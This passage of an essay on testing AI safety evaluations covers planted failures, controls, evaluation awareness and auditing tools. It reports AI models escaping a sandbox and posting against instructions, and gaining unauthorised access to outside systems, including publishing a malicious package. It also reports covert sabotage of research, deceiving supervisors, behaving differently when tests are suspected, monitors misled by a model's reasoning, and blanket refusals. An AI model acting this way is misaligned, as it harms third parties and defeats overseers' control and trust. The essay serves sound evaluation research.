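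The researchers also trained o4-mini to covertly sabotage an imaginary "GPT-5", then gave it the training against scheming. This repair suppressed the planted goal in most situations, but the model still gave misaligned answers 36% of the time when communicating with supposed trusted allies. It also sometimes committed sabotage after concluding that it was probably in a test of its honesty, so awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A tester who had checked only the situations where the repair worked would have reported a nearly complete recovery.

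Repairs can also wear off. After further training aimed at general abilities, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the share of cases in which it cited the rules fell from 82% to 66%. A developer who continues training a repaired model therefore needs to repeat the test afterward.

### Replaying real incidents

A model is less likely to recognise a test if the test recreates real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a repair tested this way. During internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got around its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It also posted results publicly although OpenAI had told it to use only Slack. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company suspended access, built new evaluations from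 the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging one action at a time.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

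Like an older model with a known fault, a recorded incident is a positive control without traces of planting, and it is already known that the situation can provoke the failure. But a replay leaves out any misbehaviour that the old monitoring missed, and the new monitoring may miss it too. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards using what it learned from the failures, so good results on the same incidents provide little evidence about new ones.

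OpenAI also doesn't say how many misaligned actions occurred or what share the old and new safeguards caught. It describes the replayed set only as small. It doesn't explain how it identified the actions that the monitor missed, which requires a method other than the monitor itself. The severity ratings are hard to assess too. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop on one part of the system. The command timed out and did nothing, but a monitor should catch such an attempt whether or not it succeeds.

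The missing numbers matter more because replay results vary by chance. OpenAI notes that a replayed model won't always repeat its misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If an incident recurs in 30% of replays, a single replay has a 70% chance of going well without any new safeguards, and five replays have a 17% chance of all going well. When the model behaves well in a replay, there is also no misbehaviour for the monitor to catch.

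Developers could account for the randomness by running the old and new versions side by side, many times per incident. To avoid the overlap between design and testing, they could set some incidents aside before building the safeguards and replay only those. They could also vary details such as who gave the instruction the model ignored, or whether the model could undo the action. A short table could report the number of incidents, how often each recurred, and how many misaligned actions the old and new safeguards caught.

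## What should leave the score unchanged?

A score that moves whenever anything changes is as hard to interpret as a score that never moves. Suppose testers flag a model update if it worsens a deception score by five points or more. After a flag,

$$\text{odds that the update caused deception} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. If the test flags 90% of updates that cause deception and 5% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds by 18. If it flags 90% of both, a flag leaves the odds where they were, and the test is worth no more than one that never flags anything.

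Measuring *f* requires negative controls. For example, in one test an AI agent keeps a small firm's accounts. In each of 200 scenarios, the agent has made a mistake, such as paying an invoice twice, and must write a report for its manager. A judge marks whether the report hides the mistake. The table lists five negative controls for this test, from weakest to strongest.

| Control | In the deception test | False conclusion it guards against |
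|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Run the same agent on the same scenarios again | An update made the agent more deceptive, when the score varies that much by chance |
| Rewording | Ask for "an update" instead of "a report" | The agent is deceptive in general, when it reacts to one phrasing |
| Placebo fine-tuning | Train a copy on honest answers about cookery | The test detects planted deception, when it detects fine-tuning |
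| Harmless habit | Use an agent that ends every report with a fact about cheese | The test detects deception, when it detects anything odd |
| Lower ability | Use a weaker agent that never notices the double payment | The agent hid its mistake, when it didn't know about it |

### Running the same test twice

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four open models, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once among refusal, partial help and full help on 18–28% of the prompts. At temperature zero, where a model should give the same answer every time, the verdict still changed on 5–12%. In one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero came from noise in the judge's verdicts alone.

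The overall score is more stable than these percentages suggest. Suppose 25 of 100 prompts are unstable, and each gets its unusual verdict one time in five. The score then has a standard deviation of only 2 points, because most of the changes cancel out, which can't happen when a tester uses a single scenario.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether open models comply with harmful requests more or less often when the prompt describes the situation as real, hypothetical or graded. To check their software, they repeated 120 harmless prompts without changing a byte. The results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by 0.83 at most, which is one prompt in 120. This is good evidence that the software wasn't creating differences, but models rarely refuse harmless prompts, so the results probably had little room to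 vary. Repeating borderline harmful prompts would have been a harder check.

The study's main result needs another control. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% for the original prompts, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models complied less because they suspected a test, telling them that the situation was real should not also have lowered compliance. An academic framing left the average at 18.1%, so not every change of framing lowers it. Adding a serious but irrelevant sentence to the original prompts would show whether the words "real" and "grader" matter at all.

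### Format mistaken for awareness

Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure because test prompts usually look different from ordinary ones. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format of prompts independently of whether they were tests. One set of prompts came from benchmarks and another from real users. Devbunova also had a model rewrite the users' prompts as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue dataset as conversational test prompts.

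Devbunova then trained a probe on a model's internal activity to distinguish ordinary benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. The table shows how often the probe classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| | Test prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe was detecting the prompt's format rather than where the prompt came from. Making the users' prompts sound academic without changing their layout had almost no effect. A probe trained on all four groups did much better, misclassifying only 7.2% of the reformatted user prompts. However, Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources instead of the context.

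Nayan and colleagues used the same prompts to test the models' own judgements, measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. On chat transcripts, the best of 37 models scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. On the prompts that separate format from context, the best model scored 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so both lost nearly all of their apparent awareness of being tested.

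Format may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. But the remaining 0.622 is weak evidence of awareness. It came from a model with one billion parameters, and models that small were near chance on the transcripts. Another model scored 0.329, and a model can be wrong that consistently only if it is responding to something other than the context.

Models may still represent the difference internally. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote a set of questions about developer oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 58% to as low as 34%, but a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

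### The same question in other words

In mid-2026, a small team on a training programme tested 14 models with 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The variations ranged from typos and formatting to changes of tone and sentiment. The results did not show larger effects from deeper changes or steadier scores from more capable models, both of which the team had expected. The same variation often raised one model's score and lowered another's. Rewording the sycophancy prompts shifted the scores of almost all the models by more than repeating the original prompt did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

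Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect, making models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. Nayan and colleagues found that it also raised Qwen2-7B's compliance with harmful requests by 30 points. But a hypothetical question isn't quite the same as the original, so a model may have good reason to answer it differently. Testers should decide which changes are irrelevant before they see the results.

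The project was too small to establish the effect of any one wording. It used two or three original prompts per test, and ran each variation four times and each original twenty times. If a model misbehaves half the time, the difference between one variation and its original has a standard error of about 27 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues used 400 questions on developer oversight and found that even neutral paraphrases significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models.

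A published prompt can give a misleading score. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described a scenario in which GPT-4, under pressure, traded on inside information and deceived its supervisors. Another group later wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 misbehaved in over 85% of runs with the published prompt but in about 1% with shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 did not misbehave with any version.

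The group suspects that some models learned a response to this prompt in training. But Llama and Qwen 3 also failed more often on versions of about the published length, so the exact wording can't fully explain the results. The shorter versions may have lost some of the pressure that led the models to fail. Either way, neither 85% nor 1% is a good estimate of how often Llama would deceive a supervisor.

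### Training on harmless data

Placebo fine-tuning repeats the same training with harmless data, as Domingues and colleagues did to make their benign twins. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how far harmless training can move a safety score. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 3 marked as harmful.

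| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 27 | 7 |
| Maths problems | 11 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 11 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 11 | 7 | 49 | 36 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Qwen 4B's score fell by 22 points after one kind of harmless training and rose by 22 after another. A placebo therefore has to match the planted training in answer format as well as in method and length. If testers teach an agent to hide mistakes in long reports, a copy trained to answer "yes" or "no" is a poor placebo.

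Harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards, so a shift in the score after such training doesn't prove that the evaluation is faulty. But if the score shifts by a similar amount after testers plant deception, the deception may not be the cause. Testers should compare the deceptive copy with the placebo copy, which received only harmless training, rather than with the original model.

They can also build a control into the model itself. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests methods for finding leaked benchmark questions, reports that fine-tuning moves all scores, often downward. The researchers leaked 100 of 200 questions to a model during training and calculated

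$$\text{effect} = \text{change on leaked questions} - \text{change on other questions}$$

A tester could train an agent to hide only payment errors, then compare how much its score changes on payment scenarios with how much it changes on the others. If the deception spreads to other subjects, the difference between the two changes will understate it.

Placebos are also useful for testing changes to the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether giving judges packets of facts would close a gap in their scores. Placebo packets narrowed the gap for both judge families, though significantly for only one, and using real facts had no detectable further effect. The packet's format seems to have mattered more than its contents.

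### Odd habits and lost abilities

An agent that ends honest reports with a fact about cheese is an easy negative control. An agent that writes only three sentences but always admits its mistake is harder, because brevity looks a little like concealment. Investigators can easily fail such checks, as when auditors in the sandbagging game initially flagged all three benign models. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues that if an algorithm predicts something it shouldn't be tracking as well as it predicts its target, researchers have grounds to reject the claim that it measures the target. By this standard, a deception test fails if it flags the terse agent as often as the deceptive one.

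Low ability can bias the score in either direction. An agent that never noticed the double payment will leave it out of the report, and a judge comparing the report with the records may call that deception. But hiding a mistake convincingly takes skill, so a weak agent may look more honest than it is. Testers can give the agent the same records in a new conversation and ask whether they contain a double payment. If the agent can't find one, the omission is poor evidence of deception.

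Lost ability explains at least part of the two highest figures in the fine-tuning table. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, much as it did with the meaningless fragments from Paul's edited models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. This should catch gibberish, but not a fluent agent that can no longer read accounts, so testers should measure accuracy too.

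Measuring accuracy also helps when a repair makes a model look safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. In Llama 8B trained on maths, the safest version of SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but maths accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. In Qwen 4B, harmful answers fell from 8.5% to 6.6% while accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. Lost ability may explain some of Llama's improvement, but probably not Qwen's.

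Even when a model's answers are coherent, the safety result can depend on the benchmark. After maths training, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of questions and more on another.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any test made only of harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in four small models. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, first in plain text and then disguised with lookalike characters. The table shows how often each model refused.

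| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless | Disguised gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama refused disguised harmless requests just as often as disguised harmful ones, so its refusals had nothing to do with harm. Yet it looks like the safest of the four models when only the harmful requests are scored. The models' scores on those requests span only 8 points, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that four identical models would typically span 4 points by chance. On the harmless requests, the scores span 69 points.

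The disguised requests came inside a template that asked the model to work with encoded text, so Zhang and colleagues also put plain requests in the same template as a control. The template caused the narrower gap between harmful and harmless requests in two of the models, and the disguise caused it in a third. The size of the effect also depended on the disguise. Llama's gap was zero with the first disguise and 18 points with a different one. Mistral couldn't read the second disguise and refused every request, which made it look perfectly safe.

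Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Over one published sequence of training stages, refusal of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance, while the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points.

The deception test needs harmless cases for the same reason. If every scenario contained a double payment, an agent that confessed to one in every report would score perfectly. Testers should add scenarios with nothing to confess, then subtract the rate of false confessions from the rate of true ones.

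### How much movement counts?

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes counting a response only if it exceeds the responses to matched irrelevant changes and placebos. The proposal concerns whether models can tell an instruction from a quotation. If a user types "output BLUE", the model should do so, but it shouldn't obey the same words in a webpage that the user has asked it to summarise. Its behaviour should therefore change with the source of the words. Replacing "BLUE" with "GREEN" throughout should not affect whether it obeys. The measure is

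$$\text{margin} = \text{shift from the relevant change} - \text{mean shift from irrelevant changes}$$

Reynolds advises against subtracting the largest irrelevant shift, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. A mean can hide large shifts, since +12 and −12 average to zero, so Reynolds recommends also reporting the individual shifts, including the worst ones.

Reynolds also dropped an earlier rule that required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 20 points. That rule would create the same bias, because only large estimates would pass it. In the revised plan, Reynolds uses 20 points in the power calculation that sets the number of prompts and repeats, and reports the margin with its uncertainty.

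Reynolds has not yet collected data for the study that would use this measure. An 18-prompt pilot tested the software and scoring, but it included no irrelevant or placebo changes, and the prompts in each pair differed in more than the feature of interest. By Reynolds's count, only one of six related benchmarks fully includes changes that should leave the answer the same.

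## Does finding planted failures show that real ones would be found?

Suppose a deception test flags 18 of 20 models with planted deception and none of 20 harmless controls. To conclude that the test catches about 90% of deceptive models, its developer must also assume that the planted deception was at least as hard to detect as the deception that might arise in a real model.

The premise matters because a test detects some kinds of failure better than others. If kind *k* makes up a share *w* of real failures and the test catches a share *d* of that kind, then

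$$d_{\text{real}} = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Planting failures can measure *d*, the share of each kind of failure that the test catches, but only for kinds that researchers know how to plant. It can't measure *w*, the mix of failures that real training produces. Suppose the test catches 90% of blatant liars but only 20% of careful ones. If all 20 planted models lie blatantly, the developer would see the test catch 18 of them, whatever the real mix. But if 70% of real deceptive models are careful, the test would catch only 41% of real cases.

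### Artificial bugs and real ones

Programmers keep records of real bugs, so they can check whether tests that find planted bugs also find real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs with about 230,000 mutants, the small artificial faults used in mutation testing.

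For each bug, the researchers built pairs of test suites that were identical except for one test, which exposed the bug. They then checked whether the suite with the extra test also killed more mutants. It did for 73% of the bugs, so a programmer trying to raise the mutation score would have had a reason to write the test that exposed them. In a separate analysis of automatically generated suites, those that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after allowing for how much of the program each suite ran.

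For the other 95 bugs, the tests that caught the real fault killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better or new kinds of mutant could cover 32 of these bugs, but they knew of no suitable kind for the remaining 63. Bugs in this last group made up 8% of those in a charting program and 28% of those in a mathematics library, so the value of artificial faults varied a lot even among Java programs.

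Some of the agreement also arose because a test that reaches a new part of a program tends to catch any faults there, artificial or real. The mutation score rose in 94% of pairs when the extra test ran code that no earlier test had reached, but in only 59% when it ran no new code.

The sample of real bugs has a bias that is hard to avoid. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 fixes and kept those for which they could isolate the bug and reproduce it with an existing test, so every bug in the study is one that somebody noticed and that a test can expose. A comparison of planted and real AI failures would have a similar bias, because it could include only real failures that somebody had found.

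These results may not carry over to language models. Mutants and programmers' mistakes are both changes to source code, so it isn't surprising that the same tests often expose both. But fine-tuning a model to flatter people may change it in quite different ways from ordinary training that happens to produce flattery. A model might also behave better when it detects a test, which a bug can't do. And nobody has a set of confirmed cases of real misalignment as large as the set of 357 real bugs to compare with planted ones.

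Even in software, the way faults are planted affects how hard they are to detect. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants (faults made by small automatic changes to the code) resemble real faults, but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. A test can therefore do worse on planted failures than it would on real ones, as well as better.

### Four versions of the same hidden behaviour

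*AuditBench* measured how much the planting method matters for language models. Its researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show each one. They trained two of the four on 3,000 demonstrations of the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and the other two on 40,000 documents describing it.

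The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair learned to imitate answers that gave nothing away, while the other received stronger training that also penalised confessions. In a manipulation check, all 56 resulting models showed their planted behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge found the right answer among the ten. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with ordinary chat alone, and 16 more times with each of 12 additional tools. The table shows some of the results.

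| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many answers whose opening words a helper model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

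In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to use the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with chat. It often didn't use them, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a behaviour about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's lower average is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a fifteenth behaviour.

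Results varied most with how the researchers had trained the models. Plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% when that training was stronger. Its overall average was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models that learned from demonstrations. On the demonstration-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

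A likely reason is that plain-text continuation suits the way these models were made. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue a text. Similarly, when the model that praised people from Anthropic wrote messages in the role of the user, it invented users who said they worked there, as the users in its training data did. In both cases the tool seems to have recovered traces of the training material. A real failure that didn't come from such material might leave no such traces.

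Willingness to confess doesn't explain the gap. According to the researchers' *AuditBench* summary, before any training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed in response to 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on demonstrations. The stronger training against confessing cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. The two groups were then almost equally unwilling to confess, but the best tool still found the behaviour far more often in one group than in the other.

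The ranking of the tools also changed between groups of models. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it on both groups with stronger training. A researcher who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended ones that made the agent worse on harder models.

The choice of group also changes how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has one, the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and a correct guess counts as a flag. If the detection rate is 86.6%, a model that passes has a 1.5% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If the rate is 31%, the chance is 7.4%, not much lower than the 10% before the audit. A developer could honestly report either figure, depending on how the planted behaviours were trained.

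The absolute success rates may also be inflated. The agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, and with ten guesses it could be right by luck, especially about common faults such as flattery. Running the agent on ordinary Llama and counting how often its guesses matched each of the 14 behaviours would show how much luck contributed. On the other hand, the agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

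A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they trained each behaviour into the model directly and narrowly. Earlier work suggests that such training changes a small, recognisable part of what goes on inside a model. A failure that emerged gradually over a whole training run might be spread more widely and harder to find.

### Hiding an answer and hiding a behaviour

The AuditBench models hide their behaviour only when asked about it. A model trained to flatter still flatters people in ordinary conversation, and the agent often identified flattery from chat alone. Planted failures of this kind show whether an auditor can find a behaviour the model won't admit to, but not whether the auditor could catch a model that stops flattering people whenever it suspects a test.

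The blind audits described earlier had the same gap. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues planted were not trained in concealment, and the auditors did badly against sandbagging models that another team designed to defeat them. How much evaluation awareness could hide depends on whether models can tell a test from real work and whether they act differently when they can.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these for the UK AI Security Institute. They examined whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built on Petri to simulate a workplace closely modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

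To check the simulation's realism, the researchers took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulation. The real and simulated transcripts therefore covered the same kinds of work, so a model could tell them apart only by noticing something about the simulation. When the researchers showed the Claude models one transcript of each kind and asked which came from an evaluation, most did worse than chance. The best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

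The Claude models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, and with high accuracy. They often pointed out that the work was unusually sensitive, so a realistic office setting does little to disguise a test if the task itself is suspicious.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be partly harmless. If the same sensitive tasks came up in real use, a model would suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the evaluation would still be representative. This is reasonable for a model that will face such tasks regularly, but it is less reassuring if the real tasks come with months of company history or other details that a simulation lacks and that would convince the model the work is real.

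They also counted how often models suggested, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Petri's auditor can also rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try another approach. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead the auditor to conversations where the suspicion is harder to see rather than absent.

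The study found no confirmed sabotage. A judge flagged a small share of the transcripts, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false positive. Souly and colleagues say the judge was hard to tune without confirmed cases, so they relied on human readers. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

Planted failures would help with the judge but not with the cautious model. Running models like Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs through the institute's scenarios would test whether the judge can detect real sabotage. It would also show whether frequent refusals had hidden any. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research at all, which left them no chance to sabotage it.

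A failure that nobody planted is a more natural positive control. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company and objected to an experiment. It secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, although nobody had trained or told it to. So a simulated research office can provoke covert sabotage in at least one released model, and a judge can recognise it.

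Ten of the 12 models tested showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs. But Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they hadn't found a version that would lead it to sabotage.

Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so mentioning a test made no clear difference. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts for their main examples in which the model never mentioned a test, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

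### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has tried to reduce the suspicion itself. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers found features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were related to evaluations and grew more active during training. They then altered the activity to suppress these features, a technique called steering. With the features suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases gave more misaligned answers.

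Anthropic tried this again with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, which reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in evaluations. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises people trying to misuse it, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real attempts.

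If the first explanation is right, the evaluation overstates the model's safety, but if the second is right, the original score was fair and the researchers disabled a working safeguard. As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which. One way would be to apply the same steering to recorded misuse attempts by real users. If the model became more cooperative there too, the suppressed features would be helping it refuse real requests, not only test prompts.

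A small effect from steering is also hard to interpret. According to thezvi, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned a test but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. The experiment needs a positive control, a model known to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it. If steering brings out the planted behaviour in that model, a small effect in Opus 4.6 is more informative. Hua reports training model organisms that act differently in evaluations, which is the kind of model this check requires.

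Sometimes a developer decides that a model's awareness of being tested has made a result unusable. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, the model often said it was being tested in all three. Because the set consisted of many variants of these three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so.

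This problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Tests with older planted failures may therefore be less informative about newer models, because a model organism built from a model that seldom notices tests can't show how well an evaluation works on one that often does.

### Four incidents that the audits did not predict

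Real incidents allow a more direct check, because developers had assessed some of the models involved before learning of the incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left it available.

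In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

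Anthropic identifies two underlying faults: reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For example, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical in a business evaluation, then rationalised it and did it. But Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

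The reason was not concealment. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done or to evade oversight. The company had simply never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. When it built one, the fault was easy to see:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
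| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

An audit can catch every planted failure and still miss a real one, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on planted failures. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught every saboteur, but those saboteurs also misbehaved in ordinary coding tasks, so an audit of ordinary tasks could find them. The worst behaviour of Mythos 5 appeared in a situation that the audits didn't include, so catching the saboteurs gave no assurance about Mythos 5. Treutlein and colleagues claimed only that an audit could catch an overt saboteur.

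In every run of the new exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly said that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The simulated runs therefore can't show how these models would act if they were convinced that the targets were real. The automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

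These models behaved worse when they thought, or claimed to think, that nothing was real, unlike models that behave well because they recognise a test. A planted failure that activates only when a model believes it is unobserved would not have revealed this. A more realistic simulation might have made the models look safer.

Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of eight production models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This is a good positive control because the training didn't target that attack, and the result shows that a model inclined to attack can do so in this scenario. But Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, was among the eight that didn't attack.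 Testers who had only this scenario would have had no warning about it, even though their positive control had succeeded.

The general alignment evaluations may also have been too insensitive. During development, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few exercises that teach a model to respect limits, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but by no more than the usual variation between runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later test aimed at biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, while a copy trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8.

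Real incidents can expose faults in monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, designed mainly to catch sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the figure rose to about 50%. The model had concluded in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor had accepted that conclusion. In a test with a planted saboteur whose reasoning openly mentions a secret goal, giving the monitor that reasoning would appear to help.

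Known incidents are an incomplete sample of real failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but did not cover the set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%, and people already knew how to find these incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

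### Cheap exposure and false assurance

The case for planting failures is that a missed one is more informative than a detected one. An evaluation that misses a model instructed to flatter everyone will probably also miss subtler flattery in a real model. Testers can find this out with little effort, and the conclusion doesn't depend on how common real flattery is.

Tests with planted failures can also limit what a developer may claim. If real hidden behaviours are at least as hard to find as planted ones, the detection rate for planted behaviours is an upper bound on the rate for real ones. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent succeeded in about a third of its runs, even though it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. If that agent found nothing in a new model, nobody could reasonably use the result as evidence that the model has no hidden behaviours.

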